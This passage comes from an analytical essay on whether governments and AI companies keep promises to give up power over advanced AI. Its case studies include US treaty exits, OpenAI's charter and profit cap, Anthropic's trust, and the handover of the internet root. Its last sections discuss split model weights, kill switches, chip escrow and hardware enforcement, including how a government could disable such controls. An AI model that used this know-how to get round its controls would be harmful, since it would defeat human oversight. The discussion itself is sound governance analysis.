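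The US departure from the World Health Organization is more informative. Like MacAskill's draft, the WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current financial year. The United States gave notice and left in January 2026, but with about $260 million unpaid, by the organisation's count. If nobody could enforce a condition this small, a voting rule over superintelligence would need more than a written commitment to hold.

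The 66 bodies also included the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Congress's approval, which Roosevelt's atomic promise to Britain lacked, therefore does not guarantee that a later president will keep a commitment. A president may try to leave such a treaty without asking Congress again, and American courts have never clearly settled whether this is legal.

Some of these exits follow earlier exits and returns. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, in 1984, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. It has also left the Paris agreement twice. Other governments can see and influence American debates, as Ikenberry says, but those debates produce successive governments that disagree about whether to belong at all, so his point about democracies works against him here.

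MacAskill's interim period could last until 2045, through five American presidential elections. If each had a 20% chance of producing a president who would leave the project, the chance of at least one would be about 67%. The 20% may be too high for the first few years, because the United States could lose chips, money and half the data centres by leaving an AI project early, whereas it loses very little by leaving UNESCO. The risk may be higher than 20% later, if the project has succeeded and the United States no longer needs its partners.

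## OpenAI's promises to limit its own control and profit

Companies should be easier to hold to a promise than countries, because courts and regulators have authority over them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the leader in this case and a good test of how much that authority helps. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Within four years it had promised to help a careful rival that got ahead, to cap its investors' profits and to keep a charity in charge, and enough time has passed to see what became of each. Its first argument about giving up control was between its own founders.

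### Musk's offer to give up control quickly

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised that computing power would cost billions of dollars, far more than donors were giving. They agreed with Elon Musk, their co-chair and largest donor, that the next step was a for-profit company, and spent about six weeks negotiating who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published emails from these talks in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

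In mid-September Musk proposed a board on which his group of investors could appoint four directors. Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman would hold the other three seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to twelve or, more probably, sixteen members. With sixteen, his share of the votes would fall from four sevenths to a quarter.

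Musk's own rules would have let him keep control of the board for as long as he liked. Adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have blocked it. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven. The emails contain no evidence that he planned to do this, and the other three founders could have used the same rule to reject anyone he proposed.

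On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they feared Musk would keep absolute control as the company got close to AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary". As evidence they cited the negotiations, in which he had said that he hated being a chief executive but insisted on the title so that everyone would know who was in charge.

Musk had reassured them that they could always leave. They replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was really on track to build AGI. This is the power shift problem within a single company. Their threat to resign was the penalty P in the inequality S ≥ K − P, and they expected it to weaken just when they might need it.

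In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they couldn't understand why Altman cared so much about becoming chief executive, and that his stated reasons kept changing. They also admitted that they had avoided the subject of control partly because they were thinking about the money they might make.

Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for them to create a startup. He had a commitment problem of his own, because the others could take his money, learn what they needed and then leave to compete with him.

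Musk and OpenAI later gave conflicting accounts of this period in court. According to Musk's filing, he insisted that any new company support the nonprofit's mission, while his co-founders secretly planned to make money without him. The filing quotes private notes from November 2017 in which Brockman wrote that if they committed to the nonprofit and became a "b-corp" (a company with a social purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

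OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts from the same records, in which Musk himself discusses how to turn the nonprofit into a company. OpenAI says that Brockman's notes were about a commitment that Musk wanted but Brockman and Sutskever never gave, and that Musk knew they preferred a for-profit. It also says that Musk demanded majority ownership and, when they discussed who would succeed him, talked about his children controlling AGI.

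The documents support part of each account. Musk did favour a for-profit company and asked to control it at first. But Brockman predicted in his notes that Musk would say, correctly, that they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. Both sides chose their extracts for a lawsuit, and Musk has owned a competing company, xAI, since 2023. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, an outside account, confirms that the dispute was about how much power one person would hold if OpenAI succeeded.

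Musk left the board in February 2018. Nobody ever found out whether he would have given up control.

### The pledge to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter two months later, and it contains one of the clearest promises any AI developer has made to step aside. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

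The promise covers only a race that OpenAI is losing. If OpenAI gets close first, this clause doesn't oblige it to slow down or share its lead. Keeping the promise would still be a real sacrifice, because OpenAI would give up its chance of coming first.

OpenAI would decide for itself whether the condition had been met. A project with a 30% chance of success each year has a 51% chance over two years, which just meets the condition. At 25% a year, the chance over two years is 44%, and OpenAI can keep competing. No outsider could prove that the higher estimate was right. OpenAI could also conclude that a rival was close but not careful enough, and people at AI companies often believe this about their rivals.

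OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition. It came closest to joining forces with one in November 2023. According to press reports, its board asked Anthropic about a merger during a leadership crisis, and Anthropic declined.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of five principles. Euronews (2026) compared them with the Charter and found no mention of stepping aside in the new principles. One of them, "adaptability", requires OpenAI to be ready to change its positions as it learns more. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change. By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing the five principles in a public policy agenda as the guide to its work.

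The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that month. In a 2025 deal with state officials, OpenAI had agreed to publish it and to use its principles to carry out the company's mission. The pledge to stop competing therefore formally remains in place, though OpenAI's newer statement of its guiding principles omits it. A court could easily tell whether OpenAI had taken the Charter down, but would struggle to decide whether a rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI.

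### The profit cap

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but was controlled by OpenAI's nonprofit. In *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) explained that it would cap the returns of investors and employees, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment.

TechCrunch gave the example of someone who invests $10 million, for whom the cap takes effect only after $1 billion in returns. Here is how the money would be divided at different levels of success:

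| Total return on $10 million | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

The cap was meant for a very unusual outcome, although critics thought it was too high to matter because hardly any investment returns 100 times its cost. An open letter by the campaign Not For Private Gain quotes Altman as saying in 2020 that a successful OpenAI could perhaps capture all future value in the universe, and that no single group of investors should have it.

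OpenAI negotiated its profit cap separately with each investor. It expected later investors to accept lower multiples because they were taking less risk. Fortune (2019) confirmed that Microsoft, which invested that July, wasn't part of the 100-fold round. But *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 620 times after ten years and over 3,800 times after twenty.

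OpenAI had also reserved the right to change the arrangement "as the world changes", and in May 2025 it announced that it would remove the cap. Altman told reporters that demand for AI was much higher than expected and that a simpler structure would make it easier to raise capital (Fortune, 2025). In a letter to employees, he argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies.

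This argument is weaker than it sounds. If no company came to dominate, investors' returns would be smaller and the cap would take less from them, so keeping it as insurance would cost them fairly little. But it might soon have cost them more. If the first investors bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, they would have reached their cap when it was worth about $300 billion, ignoring the issue of new shares. By October 2025 it was worth about $500 billion. The promise was easy to keep while nobody was near the limit, and OpenAI dropped it at about the time it would have started to cost some investors money.

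### The board that dismissed Altman

The nonprofit's control was supposed to protect all the other promises. Its board could dismiss the chief executive, only a minority of its members could hold a stake in the company, and investors had agreed in writing that the Charter came before their profits.

On 17 November 2023 the board used its power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. The staff also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

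The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they couldn't keep the company running without the people who wanted him back. Just as Roman dictators needed soldiers who would obey them, OpenAI's board needed engineers who would keep working. If those engineers had left for Microsoft, the board would have controlled an almost empty company while the work continued elsewhere.

The directors may also have been wrong about Altman, and they gave the staff so little explanation that even a good case would have failed. A better-prepared board might have won. But the episode probably made later boards more reluctant to try, and surviving it strengthened Altman's position. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, complained in Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) that OpenAI had led the industry in rushing out risky technology ever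 since.

### What the attorneys general changed

OpenAI next proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. It could do this without a board fight, but only if the attorneys general of Delaware and California did not object. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters and assets in California, and each state's attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

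After the two attorneys general intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The final restructuring took effect that October. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares. These are the main conditions that the two states obtained:

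- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see its papers.
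- California gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or of mission.

This is the best evidence in OpenAI's history that outsiders can enforce a promise. The attorneys general had legal authority that OpenAI couldn't ignore, they used it before the change took effect, and OpenAI gave up a plan it had publicly announced. The resulting agreement is also more precise than the arrangement it replaced. Disputes go to a named court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

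The arrangement still has gaps, because the Foundation's powers come from a special class of shares, Class N, and last only as long as it holds them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's own board decides whether to give up those shares. California would presumably get 21 days' notice and could go to court, but it has no automatic veto.

The two boards also have mostly the same members, so most of the Foundation's directors oversee themselves. Delaware required only that, within a year, at least two of them not also sit on the company's board. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That seems too strong, since the nonprofit tried to do so in November 2023, but it fairly describes the period since.

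Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Class N shares would also let the Foundation keep choosing the company's directors even if it sold its whole 26% stake. They belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI and see this as a risk for investors. For the public, it is one of the more reassuring parts of the design, because the Foundation could sell shares to pay for its charitable work without losing control.

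#### A quarter of everything, or everything above a limit

The Foundation's fixed share replaced its claim on profits above the cap. Which of the two is worth more depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps of all investors and employees add up to $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received all profits above that amount and none below it.

| Total value to divide | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
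|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The two arrangements are worth the same to the Foundation if OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion. The Foundation gains from the change if OpenAI is worth less than that, and it also owns something valuable now. It loses if OpenAI is worth more, and it loses most in the extreme case for which OpenAI created the cap. The Foundation also received rights to more shares if OpenAI's value rises enough, which would recover part of that loss.

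#### How Microsoft protected itself

Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end when OpenAI achieved AGI, so someone had to decide when that had happened, much as someone would have to decide when the danger had passed. Originally OpenAI's board made that decision, which meant OpenAI could have ended those rights by declaring AGI itself. Under the October 2025 agreement, a panel of independent experts had to verify the claim. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first.

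The agreement therefore had both an outside judge and a fixed date, which together are much harder to manipulate than either party's opinion. Microsoft could insist on these terms because it was a large shareholder with good lawyers and computing power that OpenAI needed. The Charter's pledge to stop competing has neither a judge nor a date, and when OpenAI wrote it, the Charter's beneficiaries had nobody with similar leverage to insist on them.

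### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI in late 2026

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for abandoning OpenAI's original charitable mission. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the for-profit to be dismantled, according to Michigan Public.

On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine in Oakland, California, rejected Musk's claims after about two hours, finding unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, as DW explains, but the judge accepted its verdict and said that substantial evidence supported it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits and did not decide the allegations themselves. Musk said he would appeal.

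No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI's early promises were binding. The verdict shows a weakness in relying on lawsuits to enforce a promise that takes years to carry out. OpenAI moved away from its original form over several years, and each step had a plausible explanation. Someone who waits to see whether the promiser means well can lose the right to sue before the breach is obvious. A promise to give up an AI lead might be broken gradually in the same way, so the agreement should specify when the time limit for complaints starts.

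The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $26.8 billion of this was rights to shares, and the rest was its existing stake, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of the total. That percentage is an unfair measure of its generosity, because it had only $14 million at the start of the year and got its stake in October. But the public has so far received much less from the arrangement than the $167 billion figure suggests.

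More changes may be coming. In July 2026 OpenAI was discussing whether to give the American government a 5% stake (The American Bazaar, *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO*, 2026). California's attorney general was also investigating OpenAI that month, according to Bracy and Aguilar. In September Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it wanted to put safety and alignment first. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) describes the plans as on hold.

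### The Windfall Clause

OpenAI could drop its profit cap because it had kept the right to change its own structure. A contract with outsiders would be harder to escape. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed one in *The Windfall Clause*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever became enormous. The report measures profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and suggests brackets like those of an income tax:

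| Annual profit as a share of world output | Portion of that bracket given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output is $100 trillion, a company with profits of $2 trillion would pay nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last trillion. That comes to $209 billion, or about 10% of its profits. A company with profits of $20 trillion would pay about a third of its profits.

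Signing costs a company little while such profits are unlikely and far away. Suppose a company sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $2 trillion in a single year twenty years from now, and discounts future money at 10% a year. The promise costs it about $31 million in today's terms, which it might recover through goodwill from employees, customers and governments. If it sees a 10% chance of those profits in five years, the cost is about $13 billion. Forethought's case for early agreements between states uses the same reasoning, which implies that AI companies should sign soon, because otherwise they probably never will. They still have a little time. EconoTimes puts OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, so it would owe nothing even if all of that were profit.

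A signatory could try to avoid paying by moving its profits. In the example above, a company that shifted $1.5 trillion of its $2 trillion to a sister company that hadn't signed would owe $4 billion instead of $209 billion. It could also spend the money on new data centres or pay it to employees before it counted as profit. The drafters could cover sister companies and define profit strictly, but the company's excellent lawyers, perhaps including AI ones, would have decades to find loopholes.

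Enforcement is the more serious difficulty. Someone needs the legal right to sue, so the contract must name a beneficiary, such as a foundation, that will still exist and want to sue in thirty years. A court would then have to collect hundreds of billions of dollars from a company that its own government might depend on. The government could also excuse the company by changing the law. A company earning a tenth of world output would be more powerful than most states, and P could be as weak against it as against a dominant country.

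Even under a clause that worked perfectly, the company would share only the benefits of its AI and would keep control of it. But the clause would probably reduce K, the value of staying dominant, because the company would have to give half of its most extreme profits to others.

No major AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's original cap came closest, and was much stricter at the top because it would have taken 100% of returns above the limit.

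### Anthropic's trust and its changing commitments

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, chose a different safeguard for its mission. It is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, rising to a majority within four years.

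The people who choose Anthropic's directors are therefore separate from the directors, an improvement on OpenAI's overlapping boards. The trust also gained its power in stages, on a schedule that investors accepted when they put in their money. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe in case the design turned out badly, but it also leaves the trust weakest against united investors. The trust has never faced anything like OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff would side with it against a popular chief executive.

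Anthropic has revised its own safety promises several times. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In May 2025, shortly before applying its stricter security standard for the first time, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders.

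The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others raced ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular risk reports. It said it would still consider delaying development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

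Anthropic's argument may well be right, and the company was open about the change. But competition was already fierce in 2023, and a pause was always going to hurt Anthropic most when competition was strong, which is the reason it later gave for dropping the commitment. The remaining commitment applies mainly to a company in the lead, so it is relevant to a promise to step back. Anthropic would judge for itself whether it was in the lead and whether the danger was serious.

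Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down. In November 2026, Amodei announced that it would postpone the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No written rule required the delay. Whether a company keeps the spirit of a promise evidently need not depend on whether it has deleted the text.

The delay probably had little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of six weeks. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors had no obligation to wait. The delay is a slightly better signal than a purely financial sacrifice, but a leader that meant to keep its advantage could easily accept losing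 three days.

Amodei hopes to turn such steps into law. The November essay proposes legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside them. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development. The law would bind Anthropic's American competitors too, which would remove most of its objection to pausing alone. Anthropic couldn't undo the law by revising its own policy, though it could lobby Congress to repeal it.

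### How well companies keep smaller promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models before release, reporting the models' limits and protecting their weights from theft. The researchers turned each commitment into specific criteria and based the scores on what the companies had disclosed publicly.

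The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would get no credit, so the low security scores may reflect secrecy as much as neglect. Anyone relying on a company's promise would find it hard to tell which. OpenAI ranked first in the same year it announced the end of its profit cap, so a high score is little evidence about larger promises. Publishing a report on a model's limits is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a claim on future profits.

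OpenAI did less to keep a more expensive promise. In July 2023 it said that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI, over the following four years. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024 that the team responsible never received anything close to this and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. OpenAI never said how much computing power the 20% came to or when in those four years the team would get it, and only people inside the company could see that the team wasn't receiving it.

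## Shared control of key systems: the internet's root and proposals for AI

Outsiders could more easily check and enforce promises like OpenAI's if they held part of the controls. Under multi-party control, a system works only if several independent parties agree, so it is harder for the leader to break its promise quietly.

The internet has had a modest form of shared control since 2010, over the key that protects its master list of domain names. The American government promised to give up its formal power over that list by 2000 but did not do so until 2016.

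### America's promise to leave the root

Every domain name depends on a short list called the root zone file. When a computer looks up example.org, it first has to find the servers responsible for .org, which the root zone file lists. Someone who controlled the file could delete a country's domain, such as .br for Brazil, and cut off every site that used it.

The American government paid for much of the early internet and so ended up in charge of this list. *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), announced a plan to hand that role to a new private non-profit corporation, soon named ICANN. The government hoped to finish the handover before 2000 and called 30 September 2000 the "outside" date.

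This promise was weaker than it sounded, because the date applied only if the new corporation was established and stable by then, the government would judge whether it was, and the statement had no legal force. The government was still in charge when the date passed. It said in NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005) that it would "maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root zone file, because the world economy needed a stable internet.

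The type shift problem explains part of the delay, since Bill Clinton's administration had made the promise and George W. Bush's had to keep it. Some governments also wanted to put the root under an international body that American officials didn't trust. The reason the American government gave was that any change to the internet's management looked riskier as the world came to rely on it. That reason is more worrying for AI, because a leading AI power could give it every year and sincerely believe it.

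On 14 March 2014 the government changed course again. NTIA asked ICANN to organise a plan for the handover, which needed broad support and had to meet four conditions. It had to:

- support the existing style of management, in which companies, engineers, governments and campaigners all take part
- keep the domain name system secure and stable
- meet the needs of the people and organisations that rely on it
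- keep the internet open

NTIA added that it would reject any plan that put governments in charge.

The official reason for the timing was that ICANN had matured. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, which began in June 2013, may have been another reason. The Centre for Internet & Society recounts that Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, told the UN that September that Brazil would propose a new international framework for governing the internet. The organisations that run the internet's technical systems, including ICANN, then met in Montevideo and called for a faster end to the American role. An account from Georgia Tech also says the American government acted under intense international pressure.

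American officials denied that Snowden's leaks had anything to do with the announcement. The Strategist's *Governing the Net* (2014) argued that the leaks had nevertheless been decisive, and that the announcement was a shrewd way to deflect criticism. According to CircleID (2014), government records obtained under a freedom of information request don't settle the question. Pressure seems a better explanation than ICANN's gradual improvement, which doesn't explain why the announcement came just nine months after the first leaks.

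The penalty P in the inequality S ≥ K − P had risen, because a group of large countries that no longer trusted the United States could have set up a rival to the root zone file. The file has authority only because network operators around the world choose to use it, and a few rivals already existed in the 1990s. K was small, because approving changes to the file had become largely procedural. A dominant AI power would probably be in the opposite position, because its rivals couldn't make its AI harmless by agreeing to ignore it.

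The handover still took two and a half years. Congress repeatedly barred NTIA from spending money on giving up its role, as Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016) describes. The planning also ran late, and NTIA extended ICANN's contract by a year, to 30 September 2016, with options for up to three more years, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*. In August 2016 NTIA decided not to use those options. Four states then asked a federal court in Texas to stop the handover. NTIA's head announced in *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016) that the court had refused and that the contract had expired as of 1 October.

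The handover was easier because the government's power rested on a contract with an expiry date. The last ban on spending for the handover covered the budget year that ended on the same day as the contract, and Congress didn't renew the ban in time. NTIA only had to let the contract expire, so opponents needed a new law or a court order to stop the handover.

The United States kept some power over the internet's root after the handover. ICANN is a non-profit corporation in California, and NTIA reported that Verisign, another American company, would continue to maintain the root zone file under a contract with ICANN. American courts and legislators can still give orders to both. The US government also chose who received its power and ruled out the governments that had been asking for it. China would feel little safer if the United States handed an AI lead to a similar non-profit in California.

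### How strangers guard the root's key

Controlling who edits the list doesn't stop someone from sending computers a forged copy, so since 2010 the root has carried digital signatures. A secret key produces each signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The most important secret key is the root's key-signing key, which authenticates the key that Verisign uses for everyday signing.

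An ICANN affiliate that performs the functions of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the key-signing key at two secure sites, in Virginia and California, inside devices that can sign with the key without revealing it. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), staff can activate a device only with the credentials of three of the site's seven "crypto officers". None of the officers may be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists fourteen officers from thirteen countries, including one officer from the United States and others from Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe.

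Each officer brings a key that opens a safe deposit box holding the smart cards for the device. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the security comes from the boxes and the people watching. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* describes an administrator who follows a script, a witness who records any departure from it, two people who each open a different safe, and an outside auditor. At least thirteen people must attend, and members of the public can volunteer to watch.

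Signatures can be made in advance, but each is valid for at most 21 days and normally must expire within 180 days of signing. IANA therefore has to keep asking the officers to come back. If they all refused, the signatures would run out within about six months, much as a power with a sunset clause ends unless legislators renew it.

The sites could also lose the key, for instance if every device failed, so they keep encrypted backups. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that decrypts the backups, and any five of them can rebuild that key. The current holders are from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago, with two from the United States. They keep the smart cards containing their shares themselves and, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, must prove every year that they still have them.

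None of these volunteers has a veto. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the deposit boxes if the officers are unavailable and a signature is about to expire. If the share holders are unavailable, staff can make a temporary new key. Staff must film what they do, so the volunteers make abuse hard to hide, but the volunteers can't prevent it. The American government had earlier considered a stronger design. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from 2008, divides the signing key itself among several separate operators.

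### A secret that five can rebuild and four can't

To split a key, operators usually use a secret-sharing scheme, which balances the risk of loss against the risk of theft (Obser and Pels, 2025, *DNSSEC Key Restore*). The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known one in 1979. Simply cutting the key into seven pieces would work poorly, because losing one piece would destroy the key and a thief with six would have most of it.

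The method relies on a fact about curves. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and five determine a curve of the form

f(x) = s + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴.

The secret is s, the height of the curve where x is zero. The dealer picks a, b, c and d at random and gives holder 1 the value f(1), holder 2 the value f(2), and so on. To keep the numbers small and hide any pattern, everyone divides each result by a prime number and keeps only the remainder.

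Suppose the prime is 11, the secret is 6, and the dealer picks 3, 1, 4 and 2. Then f(1) = 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5. The seven shares are:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 5 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

For a curve of this kind, the first five holders can recover the secret with the formula

s = 5f(1) − 10f(2) + 10f(3) − 5f(4) + f(5).

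This gives 25 − 30 + 80 − 50 + 3 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. Any other five holders can do the same with different multipliers. Holders 3 to 7, for example, would use 35, −105, 126, −70 and 15 and get −852, which is also 6 more than a multiple of 11.

If holder 5 refuses to help, the other four can work out that the secret is 25 plus the missing share, which could be anything from 0 to 10. Each possibility gives a different secret, so the four know no more than somebody with no shares. Neither a faster computer nor a superintelligent AI would help them, because their shares don't contain the missing information.

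A higher threshold gives more protection against corrupt holders but makes it more likely that lost shares will leave the secret unrecoverable. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that five or more are corrupt is about 0.02%. But if each has a 10% chance of losing their share, there is a 2.6% chance that three or more will lose theirs, which would make the secret unrecoverable. Governments don't behave independently, however, since allies tend to agree with one another.

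### Dividing control of an AI model

MacAskill's plan for an international AI project, published by Forethought, would split control of the technology as well as the votes. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its model weights and distribute parts of them among the nine founding members. Two thirds of those members, or six, would have to agree to decrypt the weights.

The United States would need five partners. Four of the founders are its intelligence partners, so it might need to persuade only one other founder, such as Germany or Japan. But any four founders could refuse, which is a real check on a president acting alone.

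Splitting protects the weights only while they are in storage. The root's key is 2,048 bits long, and one small device can use it a few times a year without releasing it. A large model runs all day on thousands of chips, which need the decrypted weights. Some chips can hide data from their operators, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing ones may not withstand a well-resourced government. The staff of the data centre where the model is trained could also copy the weights before anyone encrypts them, so the founders would need to share control of the data centre from the first day of training.

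MacAskill would also give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. One founder could then presumably stop a data centre by itself, although unlocking the weights would take six. The switches are meant to prevent an American takeover, but a US government planning one would start by disconnecting the switches on American soil.

A design closer to the root's expiring signatures might work better. The chips could stop unless enough founders renewed their permission every week. If the United States cut the cable carrying those permissions, its own chips would stop. This would work only if nobody could remove the check from the hardware.

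### Keeping the leader's chips abroad

In a simpler arrangement, the leader would keep some of its chips in a country it doesn't control. Patell and Guest suggest this as a form of escrow. The United States could still use the chips remotely, for business or training, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise of restraint.

Using chips held abroad as the deposit avoids the problem of when to return it. If the host returned an ordinary deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait to get its money back and then attack. Chips that remain useful to their owner can stay abroad indefinitely. They also wear out and become obsolete, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones, and its rivals would notice if it stopped.

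Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power to China's one, as Parrack estimates, and keeps three of them abroad. If the host destroyed those three after an American attack, the United States would still lead six to one. If the host gave them to China, the lead would shrink to six to four. The threat of a transfer is therefore much stronger, though China might be tempted to fake an American attack to obtain the chips.

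Nobody knows how large such a deposit should be, and the power shift problem could make any fixed amount trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But even an artefact like the original Declaration of Independence seems unlikely to deter a government bent on world domination. Chips seem better, because forfeiting them would cause the leader to lose some of the power it was trying to use.

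### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

An agreement could also build its rules into the hardware. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and controls what the chip may do. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the processor could record the contents of the chip's memory, so that inspectors could compare them with the work the owner had declared. It could also limit which other chips the AI chip may connect to. A tamper-resistant casing would destroy the chip if someone tried to break in.

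The countries could agree on new rules later and load them onto the same hardware, which would be useful while nobody knows which kinds of AI will turn out to be dangerous. The leader would keep its chips but couldn't use all of them as it liked, so a FlexHEG falls somewhere between restraint and relinquishment.

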